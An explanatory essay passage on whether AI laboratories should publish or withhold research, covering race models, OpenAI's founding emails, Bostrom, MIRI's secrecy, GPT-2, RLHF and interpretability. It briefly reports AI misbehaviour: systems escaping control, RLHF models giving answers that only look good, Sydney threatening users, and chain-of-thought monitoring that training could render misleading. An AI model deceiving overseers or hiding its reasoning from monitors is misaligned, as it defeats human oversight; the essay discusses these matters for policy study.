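Nobody knows how to measure µ or e for real laboratories, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that every team knows how dangerous its own AI is, which leaves out developers who see no danger and would skip the precautions even without a rival.

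### What later race models changed

In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it. If k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, then

probability that team 1 wins = exp(m·k₁) ÷ [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a team wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the 2013 one.

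Luck matters most for closely matched teams. In a highly decisive race, a slight cut to safety can take such a team from near-certain defeat to near-certain victory. In a less decisive race, the same cut improves its odds only a little, so it has less reason to make it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, with e at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, the more dangerous condition switches at an m of about 6. Even when decisiveness is high, public knowledge need not be much worse. For the same e and µ, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% under either condition.

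Races may be less decisive in their early stages or in novel fields, when nobody knows which approach will work. In the first years of research on nuclear fission, for example, American, German and Soviet scientists published major results in open journals, but American scientists began to conceal theirs once a bomb looked feasible.

Another of their cases illustrates the danger of secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. The case fits their model only loosely, because the harm came from a larger arsenal and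 not from careless engineering, but it does show that a country may race hard to catch a rival that is actually behind.

In both models each team makes a single choice. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that repeatedly decide whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. They find that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. If enmity is high and the lagging state is still fairly capable, it may gamble on an unsafe version because it has no other way to win, and the leader may take more risks in response. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is very far behind, it waits, and catching up increases the danger. This complicates the argument for secrecy, which rests on the assumption that a longer lead is safer.

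Stafford and colleagues also find that a safety improvement can raise total risk. A state that would have waited, or deployed a weaker version, may deploy a more powerful one once it is somewhat safer. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce risk, and states reach that level sooner when enmity is high.

A leader may also be able to trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency.) This sharing is selective, unlike releasing everything to everyone.

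### OpenAI's founding case

When OpenAI's founders announced the laboratory in December 2015, they were mainly worried about monopoly. *Should AI Be Open?* quotes an interview with the journalist Steven Levy in which Elon Musk said that one could want many AIs or a small number, and that "we think probably many is good". Sam Altman, his co-chair, wanted AI to empower individuals and contrasted this with "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". He promised that everyone would be able to use whatever OpenAI developed, without having to share any changes they made to it.

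Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Musk said that the founders had debated the question quite a bit. Altman replied that humans can contain the occasional villain because most people are good and can act together, and he expected many AIs to contain bad actors in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

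This is a reasonable argument about the abuse of power, but it assumes that the AIs are of roughly similar strength, that their owners can control them, and that defence keeps pace with attack. Bostrom later questioned the last assumption with an example from biology. If engineering a destructive microbe becomes cheap while protection against it stays expensive, then the more people who can make one, the more likely somebody is to release it, perhaps by accident.

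He also doubted that a balance of power among AIs would do much for humans. Competition among *Homo sapiens* did little for the other human species that once shared the planet. The hope is that AIs would compete for human customers as companies do, but companies operate under a state that can enforce the law. Bostrom compared people without such a state to the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to join a strong coalition and hope that it won. And if many balanced AIs were the safest arrangement, a single developer could build them all and would be better able to keep them balanced.

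The founders' private plans were less open than their public promise. In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that they would have "an ongoing conversation" about which work to release. In November he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander opened *Should AI Be Open?* with a parable. In 1920 a rich and well-meaning group, afraid that one country would monopolise the atomic bomb, pays for its own research. Its physicists discover a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from Model T Ford parts. Unless the builder gets it exactly right, it blows up half the world. The group posts instructions to every household, which prevents a monopoly, but within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed. The parable applies to AI only if AI is as easy to get wrong as the bomb, which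 was the point in dispute.

Alexander thought the founders should worry less about Dr. Evil and more about Dr. Amoral, who isn't malicious and simply wants to finish first. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control, so he tests his own for as long as it takes. Since testing takes years, Dr. Amoral "will win any fair fight". The hope had been that the best researchers would see what was at stake and join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. He loses that advantage if he publishes his work while he is still testing. Dr. Amoral can then download the plans and switch the machine on, so how soon an AI is running depends on the least careful person in the world.

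Alexander described openness as a trade-off between two risks. If AI improves slowly and is easy to control, openness prevents anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI. If AI improves very fast and is hard to control, openness helps somebody release an AI that nobody can stop. He did not think the benefit came close to justifying the danger, but he revised this judgment in 2026.

These are only two of four combinations. If takeoff is fast and control is easy, Dr. Evil becomes a real worry, and Alexander said nobody should hand him the research in that case either. Alexander hardly discussed the fourth combination, a slow takeoff with a difficult control problem. In that case, openness could help with safety as well as with power, because outsiders would have time to find faults in weaker systems before anyone built stronger ones.

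His argument that control would be difficult also depended on a fast takeoff. A developer might test an AI about as clever as a cow and find it perfectly stable. If the same system became superhuman soon afterwards, it would have many more ways to cause trouble, and the developer would have learned little about them from the earlier tests. He also guessed that once researchers had the basic principles, they might get from cow-level to human-level intelligence and beyond mostly by adding more simulated neurons. Larger networks have proved much more capable, but developers have needed years and a great deal of hardware to build them.

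Alexander then responded to the fears that might justify openness. Microsoft once looked like a permanent monopolist, but Apple and Google overtook it. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so he doubted that only the rich would have AI. If a company grew dangerously powerful, the government could regulate it or break it up. The company could overpower the government only if its AI improved too quickly for officials to respond, and at that speed giving everyone an AI wouldn't help either.

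This last step is Alexander's best argument against the founders, but it assumes too readily that government would be effective in a slow takeoff. Officials may see a company gaining power for years and do nothing, or the government may abuse AI itself. Alexander's answer to the worst of these cases was that rule by Google would be bad, but not nearly as bad as extinction. He is probably right about which outcome is worse, but that doesn't settle how to act if lasting tyranny is much more likely than extinction.

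Alexander was not sure OpenAI's founders had simply made a mistake. He had heard that competition among developers was increasing, and he wondered whether OpenAI was a desperate attempt by well-intentioned developers to catch up with the field. He hoped its leaders would have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

In August 2016, Krakovna wrote in *Clopen AI* that people who worked on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that the fear of concentrated power was justified.

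### The emails of 2 January 2016

Two weeks after Alexander's post appeared, Demis Hassabis emailed it to Musk. Hassabis ran DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that OpenAI's founders most wanted to counterbalance. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange, which has the subject line "congrats on the falcon 9".

Hassabis wrote to Musk that he had seen the OpenAI founders praising open-source AI in interviews, and that he presumed Musk realised it was not "some sort of panacea". He said there were many good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous", linked to the post for the more obvious ones, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Hassabis could well have believed all this, but he also led the laboratory with the most to lose if a rival published its own methods.

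Musk forwarded the message to Ilya Sutskever, Altman and Greg Brockman. Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied with a summary of the post's argument. He wrote that, according to the post, if a hard takeoff occurred and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, OpenAI's policy of sharing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build an unsafe one.

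He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still definitely the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" less than an hour after Hassabis wrote.

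Sutskever's summary differs from Alexander's original in two respects. Sutskever's builder is unscrupulous, while Alexander's Dr. Amoral is careless, so the builder is somewhat closer to the Dr. Evil whom Alexander had wanted to forget. Sutskever also specified a huge amount of hardware, which narrows the threat from anybody with an internet connection to a few companies and governments. However, these are also the rivals most able to use what a laboratory publishes.

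Sutskever's argument was conditional, but he recommended that OpenAI become less open in any case. He did not say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was, or why a safe AI should be harder to build. One can defend his recommendation as a precaution, since nobody could rule out a hard takeoff, but then the case for secrecy also depends on its drawbacks, and he didn't mention any.

In the email, Sutskever also gives up much of the founding argument for OpenAI. In December the founders had said that many people with their own AIs would restrain a bad one. If OpenAI shared the benefits but not the science, most people would depend on OpenAI and have no independent AI to restrain anyone with. Sutskever's reinterpretation of "Open" may be the better policy, but it addresses a different concern from the one the founders raised in December.

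The remark about recruitment shows that openness was useful to OpenAI whatever its effect on the world. A few weeks earlier, Musk had told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. Bostrom explains that publication helps with this because researchers build their reputations by publishing, and the most capable young ones have the most to gain from showing what they can do. Under Sutskever's plan, OpenAI would use openness to recruit a strong team and then withhold the team's most important results. Someone who joined because of the public promise might reasonably have felt misled.

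A one-word reply is weak evidence of a considered policy, but the founders repeated the position in March 2016. Brockman drafted an answer for a magazine's fact-checker saying that OpenAI thought it best to give its research away in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk replied that this sounded good. OpenAI put a similar expectation into its public Charter in 2018.

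### How the emails became public

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and sued it in 2024. OpenAI published part of the exchange that March as evidence that he had understood that its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". Early published copies hid the name of the person who had written to Musk, but the version from the 2026 trial identifies him as Hassabis.

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had exploited his support for a charitable project to get rich from an ordinary company, and he sought more than $100 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit arm. On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury found unanimously that he had waited too long to sue. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. The jury ruled on the deadline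 for suing, not on whether OpenAI had broken a promise to be open or whether it was wise to close.

### Bostrom on the kinds of openness

Bostrom's paper on openness is the fullest analysis of these questions from the period. He issued a first version in 2016, and the journal *Global Policy* published the final one in May 2017. He thanks Hassabis, among others, for comments.

Bostrom describes openness as a matter of degree along several dimensions. A laboratory may publish its algorithms but not its code, or describe its goals but not its data. Even the most open laboratory of the time could have been more open, for instance by letting outsiders listen to its meetings through microphones.

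Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness would do good in the near term. Software costs next to nothing to copy, so free release lets more people use it. The effect on research is less certain. If a law or custom forced every company to give its ideas away, companies might earn less from new ideas and invest less in finding them. They would still have some incentive to innovate, because an inventor has a head start while others work out how to copy the idea, and a company can sell services that go with free software. A single laboratory that chooses to be open for altruistic reasons probably speeds research up, particularly if it works on basic theory. Bostrom expected faster progress to be good on balance for the next few years, despite worries about weapons, surveillance and jobs.

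Whether openness is good in the long term depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if a superintelligent AI could greatly extend human life, even a modest delay would matter a great deal to people now alive. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would care much more about whether humanity survives the transition. On that view, faster progress has the drawback of leaving safety researchers less time. Bostrom also expected safety work to be fairly open already, so a general move towards openness would speed up other AI research more than safety work. But he thought all the effects of speed were small compared with the effects of a closer race, in which a leader can no longer pause or accept a slower, safer system without risking its lead.

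OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent any one developer from monopolising AI, and a closer race helps with that. But openness could also help a very small group build AI first. Bostrom illustrates this with a model he calls too simple to be realistic, in which building an AI takes a certain number of key ideas and each researcher has some chance of finding each idea. Suppose a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any given idea in time. Ten researchers working together then have a 63% chance. If the AI needs three ideas and nobody publishes, the group is about 290 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all three. If others have already published two of them, the group is only about seven times as likely to find the last. Since there are many more lone researchers than groups of ten, a lone researcher could then easily be first.

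This matters most if only a final idea is missing and there is already plenty of computing power to exploit it. If computing power is scarce, openness favours whoever owns the most computers, typically governments and large companies. Bostrom did not know which situation to expect. The cost of training leading systems since then suggests that computing power is scarce, which makes the lone inventor less of a worry and Sutskever's well-equipped rival more of one.

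Bostrom tentatively concluded that, for someone concerned with humanity's long-term survival, openness about science and code probably did more harm than good in the final stages of the race. Early openness seemed much less harmful. A laboratory could therefore start open and close later, which is similar to what Sutskever had proposed. But Bostrom added in a note that if opening a closed project is easier than closing an open one, a laboratory that begins by sharing may lose an option it will want later.

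He judged openness about values, goals and governance to be generally welcome. Rivals who can see that they would share in the benefits of a project's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it. In the terms of the race model, this kind of openness reduces enmity without helping anyone build an AI.

Bostrom had mixed views on openness about capabilities. He thought it might lead to more investment in control methods while there was still time. It would also show a government when to take over a leading project, which could be good or bad. Against openness, he cited the 2013 race model, in which news of capabilities can raise the risk even if it contains nothing technically useful. This is weaker evidence against openness than it might seem, because the model favours public over private knowledge in some conditions. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that those conditions are broader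 when luck affects the outcome. A laboratory that wants to hide its progress for safety would need some reason to think that the race is both close and decisive.

Safety research was the clearest case for sharing. Bostrom argued that developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get more objective feedback about what a system can do than about whether it is safe. Outside critics therefore have more to add to safety work than to capability work. Outsiders may also have less selfish motives than a company's own staff. At an exceptionally altruistic laboratory, outsiders could instead dilute the concern for the public good, but he pointed out that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are.

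Safety methods also reduce the danger directly, whereas news about capabilities helps only if somebody responds to it well. Bostrom's one condition for sharing safety methods was that it should not reveal too much other information, and he gave no test for how much was too much in a particular paper.

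## Deciding whether to publish safety research, 2018 to 2026

Laboratories had to decide for themselves which safety papers met Bostrom's condition of not revealing too much else. OpenAI set out a general policy in its Charter of April 2018. At the time it published most of its research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. Sutskever had proposed a similar policy in his 2016 email, but without the exception for safety research.

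The Charter also offered a way to reduce racing without secrecy. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A careful developer has less to fear from publishing if its nearest rival has made such a promise and will keep it. But the argument for secrecy is about careless developers, who are unlikely to make one.

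OpenAI's policy relied on being able to tell safety research from the rest. Later that year another group decided that it couldn't.

### MIRI closes its research

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, stopped publishing most of its results, although it existed to make AI safe. Nate Soares, its executive director, explained in *2018 Update* (2018) that results would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety. No prominent AI research group had done this before, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the step was useful because it would show others what happens when a group stops publishing most of its work.

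Soares's main reason was that nobody can predict what an insight about safety will lead to. Interval arithmetic, for example, calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, which guarantees that the error stays within known limits. It never makes ordinary calculation faster, so someone who discovered the equivalent for AI should tell everybody. Probability theory can't recognise cats in photographs by itself, but researchers relied on it heavily to develop the methods that can. If MIRI worked out how to build an AI with chosen goals, its theory might resemble either one. Soares therefore favoured long delays before publishing. He conceded that the danger would be smaller if existing methods were already close to producing AGI, because people would have little time to turn MIRI's theory into better AI.

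Soares also thought secrecy would help the researchers think. Some of them, including him, had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would leave the room. He doubted outsiders would miss much, since few people used even the work MIRI had published.

He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism, and it would have less contact with outsiders working on the same problems. He still predicted that the policy would, on balance, speed up MIRI's research significantly.

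Two years later Soares reported that the main closed project had "largely failed" (quoted in MIRI, *2020 Updates and Strategy*, 2020). He didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the project. By 2023 MIRI had begun to put policy and public communication ahead of research. Malo Bourgon explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that MIRI's leaders had lost hope that technical work would succeed in time, and that the public had taken warnings about AI more seriously than they expected.

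The failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake, because MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, and most attempts at something so ambitious fail whether or not anyone publishes them. But secrecy made the failure less useful to others. A researcher with a similar idea today can't look up what went wrong, and outside critics might have helped Soares find out. It is also unclear what MIRI prevented by keeping quiet. The most capable AI systems since 2018 have come from gradient descent on a much larger scale, so a theory of how to do without it would probably have made little difference to them. Soares had conceded that secrecy mattered less in a situation close to this one.

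The policy was looser in practice than it sounded. Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019, wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that he and the institute had agreed to exempt his research, and MIRI kept publishing some of its more abstract theory. Donors still found the institute hard to judge. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked for a list of outputs and budgets, and at least the hours spent on any projects too dangerous to describe. An employee replied that MIRI mostly had other reasons for not giving full accounts, such as wanting freedom to try unusual things. The employee also thought a large research push around 2020 had been "absolutely the right bet" although it produced essentially nothing, a judgment donors had no way to check.

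### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI's first well-known decision to withhold something concerned a finished model and had little to do with takeoff. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a news story convincingly for several paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published a paper and a small version but withheld the largest one. It released bigger versions over the next nine months.

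| Date in 2019 | Size of the version released (parameters) |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI watched for misuse and gave outside researchers early access. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories the model had written. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, a small difference which suggested that holding back the largest would do little to prevent misuse. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda. But by November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it.

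In August, without waiting for OpenAI, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own model of the same size, which they said anyone could reproduce for about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI had therefore kept a comparable model from the public for about six months. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in June that he would release a copy too, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. He had come to think that GPT-2 was probably harmless, but that a laboratory should be able to pause over safety without someone else rushing to undo the decision. His copy also turned out to be weaker than he had believed.

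Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect. He says it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, which means releasing each level of capability in turn so that society can adapt. He is right that no disaster followed, but nobody could have been sure of that in February 2019, and the nine-month delay did fairly little harm. The greater harm may be that people take the next warning less seriously.

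### Why AI may differ from software security

Much of the argument over GPT-2 borrowed from computer security, where experts have long debated whether to publish software flaws. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined the comparison in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They point out that a publication can help both attackers, who want to misuse a technology, and defenders, who want to prevent misuse, so the question is which group it helps more.

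How much publishing research helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. If a criminal group already knows about a flaw, they learn nothing from its publication. How much it helps defenders depends on how many people will start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to put in place.

Disclosing software flaws often passes these tests. A researcher usually tells the manufacturer first, the manufacturer writes a patch, and users install it. The patch removes the flaw, though attackers can still exploit machines whose owners are slow to install it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that one can't assume the same of AI research. A program that writes convincing false stories exploits the way people read, which a software patch can't change.

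A detector is at best a partial solution. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of machine-written articles and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If one article in a hundred is machine-written, people will have written about five out of six flagged articles.

Flaws in AI systems can also be hard to fix. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to a picture can make a neural network misidentify it, and despite thousands of papers nobody has found a complete solution. They still had reason to publish, because people who use neural networks in cars or hospitals need to know about the weakness even if they can't remove it. But they can't count on the danger passing once everyone has installed an update, as people in software security usually can.

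Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about misuse. In the argument about takeoff, the developer to worry about may not want to attack anyone, and may even read the safety papers. The same questions still apply to that developer, particularly whether it would have found the method anyway.

### Conjecture's rules for secrets

Leahy later helped found Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and write rules for the problem he had faced as a student. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers "infohazards", meaning information that would help others build more powerful AI sooner. Staff mark each project as secret, private or public. Each secret project has a written list of the individuals who may know about it. Staff may discuss a private project with a named group, such as another safety organisation. Anything that might conceivably make AI more capable starts as secret.

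The rules cover published techniques as well as inventions. Staff may not reveal that Conjecture has used a published technique to train networks faster, or even that it is interested in doing so, because this would draw attention to the technique. Anyone who deliberately leaks information, including a founder, loses their job. A private project can become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree.

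A company keeps separate lists internally because a leak becomes more likely as more people know its secrets. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, and one person's lapse doesn't make another's more likely, the chance that all of them do is 74%. It falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. If only five people know, a 95% chance each gives 77% overall. A laboratory with thousands of employees therefore can't expect to keep an idea secret for long if most of them need it for their work.

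Conjecture also acknowledged that secrecy has drawbacks, since people do better research when they can ask many others for advice. It said that 99% of ideas are "brain food", whose value lies entirely in sharing them. The policy gives detailed instructions for handling secrets but little guidance on recognising them. It lists some obvious cases, such as code that trains networks faster, and leaves the project leader and a coordinator, who was Leahy, to judge the others.

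### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how hard it can be to recognise safety research that will also make AI more capable. People compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, and he worked on it at OpenAI until early 2021. He wanted a basic method for making AI do what people want, which researchers could use to develop better ones. In November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months later.

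Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended RLHF research against critics who thought it had done more harm than good. He argued that researchers can't study how a simple method fails until somebody has made it work. For example, RLHF can teach a model to produce answers that look good to people but aren't, and researchers learn more about this from a real system than from arguing about an imaginary one. More ambitious proposals use the same parts. In one, two AIs debate each other so that a human judge can assess work that would otherwise be too difficult.

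He thought the harm was small because developers could get nearly the same commercial result by training a model to imitate good answers, and someone would soon have developed RLHF anyway. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also doubted that holding back a useful method gains as much time as it seems to, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more suddenly once they saw what it could do.

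Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He asked why, if the method was so easy to find, no laboratory outside Christiano's circle of former colleagues had built it before ChatGPT came out.

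Christiano answered that the models themselves had improved since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was free and easy to use. OpenAI had trained one recent model by imitation and its successor with RLHF, and he thought the difference between them was modest. Once Habryka explained that he was counting total investment of $200–500 billion a year, Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure, an increase of 2–5%. He thought a lasting increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka replied that this money did perhaps three to five times as much to speed up AGI as average AI investment, which would raise Christiano's estimate to roughly three to ten weeks.

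In February 2023 Microsoft's new chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened and insulted some of its users. Habryka took this as evidence for his side, since Microsoft seemed to have tried to do without RLHF and ended up with a product it couldn't sell. But his account of how Microsoft trained the model came from an outsider's guess.

Another commenter thought that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work had done neither good nor harm. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters. This is fair, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If he brought RLHF forward by a year, he gave safety researchers an extra year to study its failures and companies an extra year to make money from it.

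Neither Christiano nor Habryka could show what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano was judging his own work, and he called his estimate of a few days a wild guess. I think Habryka had the stronger argument about commercial importance, because every large developer has since trained its chatbots to follow human preferences. But that doesn't tell us how soon they would have worked out the method on their own.

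The dispute was mostly about whether to do the research rather than whether to publish it. OpenAI could have put RLHF into ChatGPT without describing it in a paper. Rivals would have found the method harder to copy, but ChatGPT's popularity would still have shown them there was something worth copying.

### The dispute over interpretability

A similar dispute arose in 2023 over mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what calculations a neural network performs. If it succeeds, developers might see that an AI is planning to deceive them, but they might also learn how to build a more capable one.

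This had already happened on a small scale. Researchers at Anthropic had described "induction heads", parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used this finding to test for an alternative to the transformer that needs less computation. They found that existing alternatives were bad at such copying and designed one that could do it. Some commercial models now use later designs from the same line of work, usually mixed with transformer layers.

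In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that the answer varies with how much a result helps with safety compared with how much it helps people build stronger AI. They suggested that researchers publish most work widely, but first show anything with obvious uses for capability to a few trusted people. Earlier that month, Soares had gone somewhat further in *If Interpretability Research Goes Well, It May Get Dangerous*. He supported the research but wanted researchers to stop publishing once they understood enough to advance the most capable systems, though they could still share results within a network of organisations that had promised not to use them that way.

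In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie doubted that interpretability would deliver most of the safety benefits its supporters hoped for. If he is right, even a small danger from publishing interpretability research may outweigh the benefits. But the danger would probably be smaller too, because research that explains little about a network is unlikely to help anyone improve it.

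Some safety researchers follow a simpler rule. If AGI developers are bound to make a discovery, these researchers keep it to themselves until somebody else publishes it, and then publish the safety work that depends on it. This does little harm if the wait is short, but the wait could last for years, and the safety work would go without criticism all that time.

The history of sparse autoencoders suggests how valuable that criticism can be. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture published early results on the technique, which is meant to separate the many concepts that a network mixes in the same neurons. Within a year Anthropic and an independent group had both shown that it worked on language models, and many others took it up. In March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a much simpler method at detecting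 harmful requests, and decided to give them less priority. The technique may still be useful, but a single laboratory working in secret could easily have trusted it for longer.

### Working out one decision

The lead and the safety delay can help a developer decide whether to publish a single paper. In the earlier case, the safety delay (S) is 12 months and the lead (L) is 18, so the careful developer finishes first by six months. Its staff have found a better way to check a model's behaviour. They expect that if they publish it, outsiders will correct and improve it, which cuts S to eight months. The paper will also give rivals useful hints, which cuts L to 16. The margin grows from six months to eight, so they should publish.

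Publishing is better than secrecy if it takes more months off S than off L. In this example, with S at eight months, publishing is worse if L falls below 14.

| Decision | S (months) | L (months) | Margin (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the paper | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Publish, with small hints for rivals | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Publish, with a useful training method | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Publish, with a major advance in capability | 11 | 10 | −1 |

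S in the first row has to be the delay with the discovery already in use, because the developer will use its own discovery whether or not it publishes. If the new method saves three months by itself and outside help saves only one more, secrecy gives an S of nine and a margin of nine. Publishing still gives a margin of eight, so it is now the worse choice. Only the time saved by other people counts in favour of publication.

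An institute like MIRI, which isn't building a powerful AI itself, shortens nobody's safety delay by keeping the method secret, so the careful developer's margin stays at six months. Publishing raises the margin to eight months, and telling only the careful developer would raise it to nine, as long as nobody leaks the method. This is the best argument for the trusted circles proposed by Soares and by Hobbhahn and Chan, although somebody has to decide which developers are careful.

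Real estimates would be much less certain, and an average can mislead. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a paper cuts S by six months and L by two, and a 20% chance that it leaves S unchanged and cuts L by eight. If S starts at 12 months and L at 18, the margin will be either ten months or minus two, which averages 7.6. That average is better than the six-month margin under secrecy, but publishing creates a one-in-five chance that the careful developer won't finish first, whereas under secrecy it certainly would. If the outcome depends entirely on who finishes first, the developer should withhold the paper.

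A developer with a lead of only nine months will lose by three months if it does nothing. Publishing the same paper would give it an 80% chance of winning by a month. A careful developer should therefore be more willing to risk publishing when it expects to lose.

### What secrecy costs

The margin does not count any benefit publishing has when the careless developer finishes first, and losing that benefit may be the most important drawback of secrecy. Suppose that under secrecy the careless developer wins 30% of the time, and half of those wins end in disaster. If the careful developer's system is always safe, the total risk is 15%. Suppose also that publishing a safety method raises the careless developer's chance of winning to 40%, but the developer uses the method and only 30% of its wins end in disaster. The total risk falls to 12%. In this example, publishing reduces the total risk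 if fewer than 37.5% of the careless developer's wins then end in disaster.

For this to work, a method has to be quick to adopt, since the careless developer won't accept much delay. Warnings may be even easier to act on. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several laboratories and universities pointed out that many current models reason in ordinary language, so people can read the reasoning and sometimes catch a model planning to misbehave. They warned that some ways of training could make the reasoning unreadable or misleading. A developer can avoid these with fairly little effort, but only if it has heard about them.

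Secrecy also leads people to repeat each other's work. Soares listed this among the drawbacks of MIRI's policy, since the longer a group keeps a result secret, the more likely someone else is to spend time rediscovering it. Repeating work can help check a result, but only if at least one group knows about the other's. The wasted effort is particularly harmful in safety research because it slows careful developers, while careless ones may not be doing the research at all.

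### What the laboratories say now

In 2025 and 2026 the main laboratories still published much of their safety work while withholding much of their other research. Anthropic had said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally didn't publish work on capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress. In 2025 it released free software for tracing how a model arrives at an answer and for automatically testing models for bad behaviour. That August Anthropic and OpenAI also published results from safety tests of each other's models. Evidence about progress is harder to classify, as Anthropic's later redactions of METR's review showed.

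Commercial reasons for secrecy can be hard to separate from safety ones. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, mainly to protect its competitive position. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, partly because it might look like retaliation against OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind said that the company does not block papers about security flaws and routinely publishes them after giving notice. A laboratory that reviews papers for commercial harm could use the same process to block inconvenient safety research.

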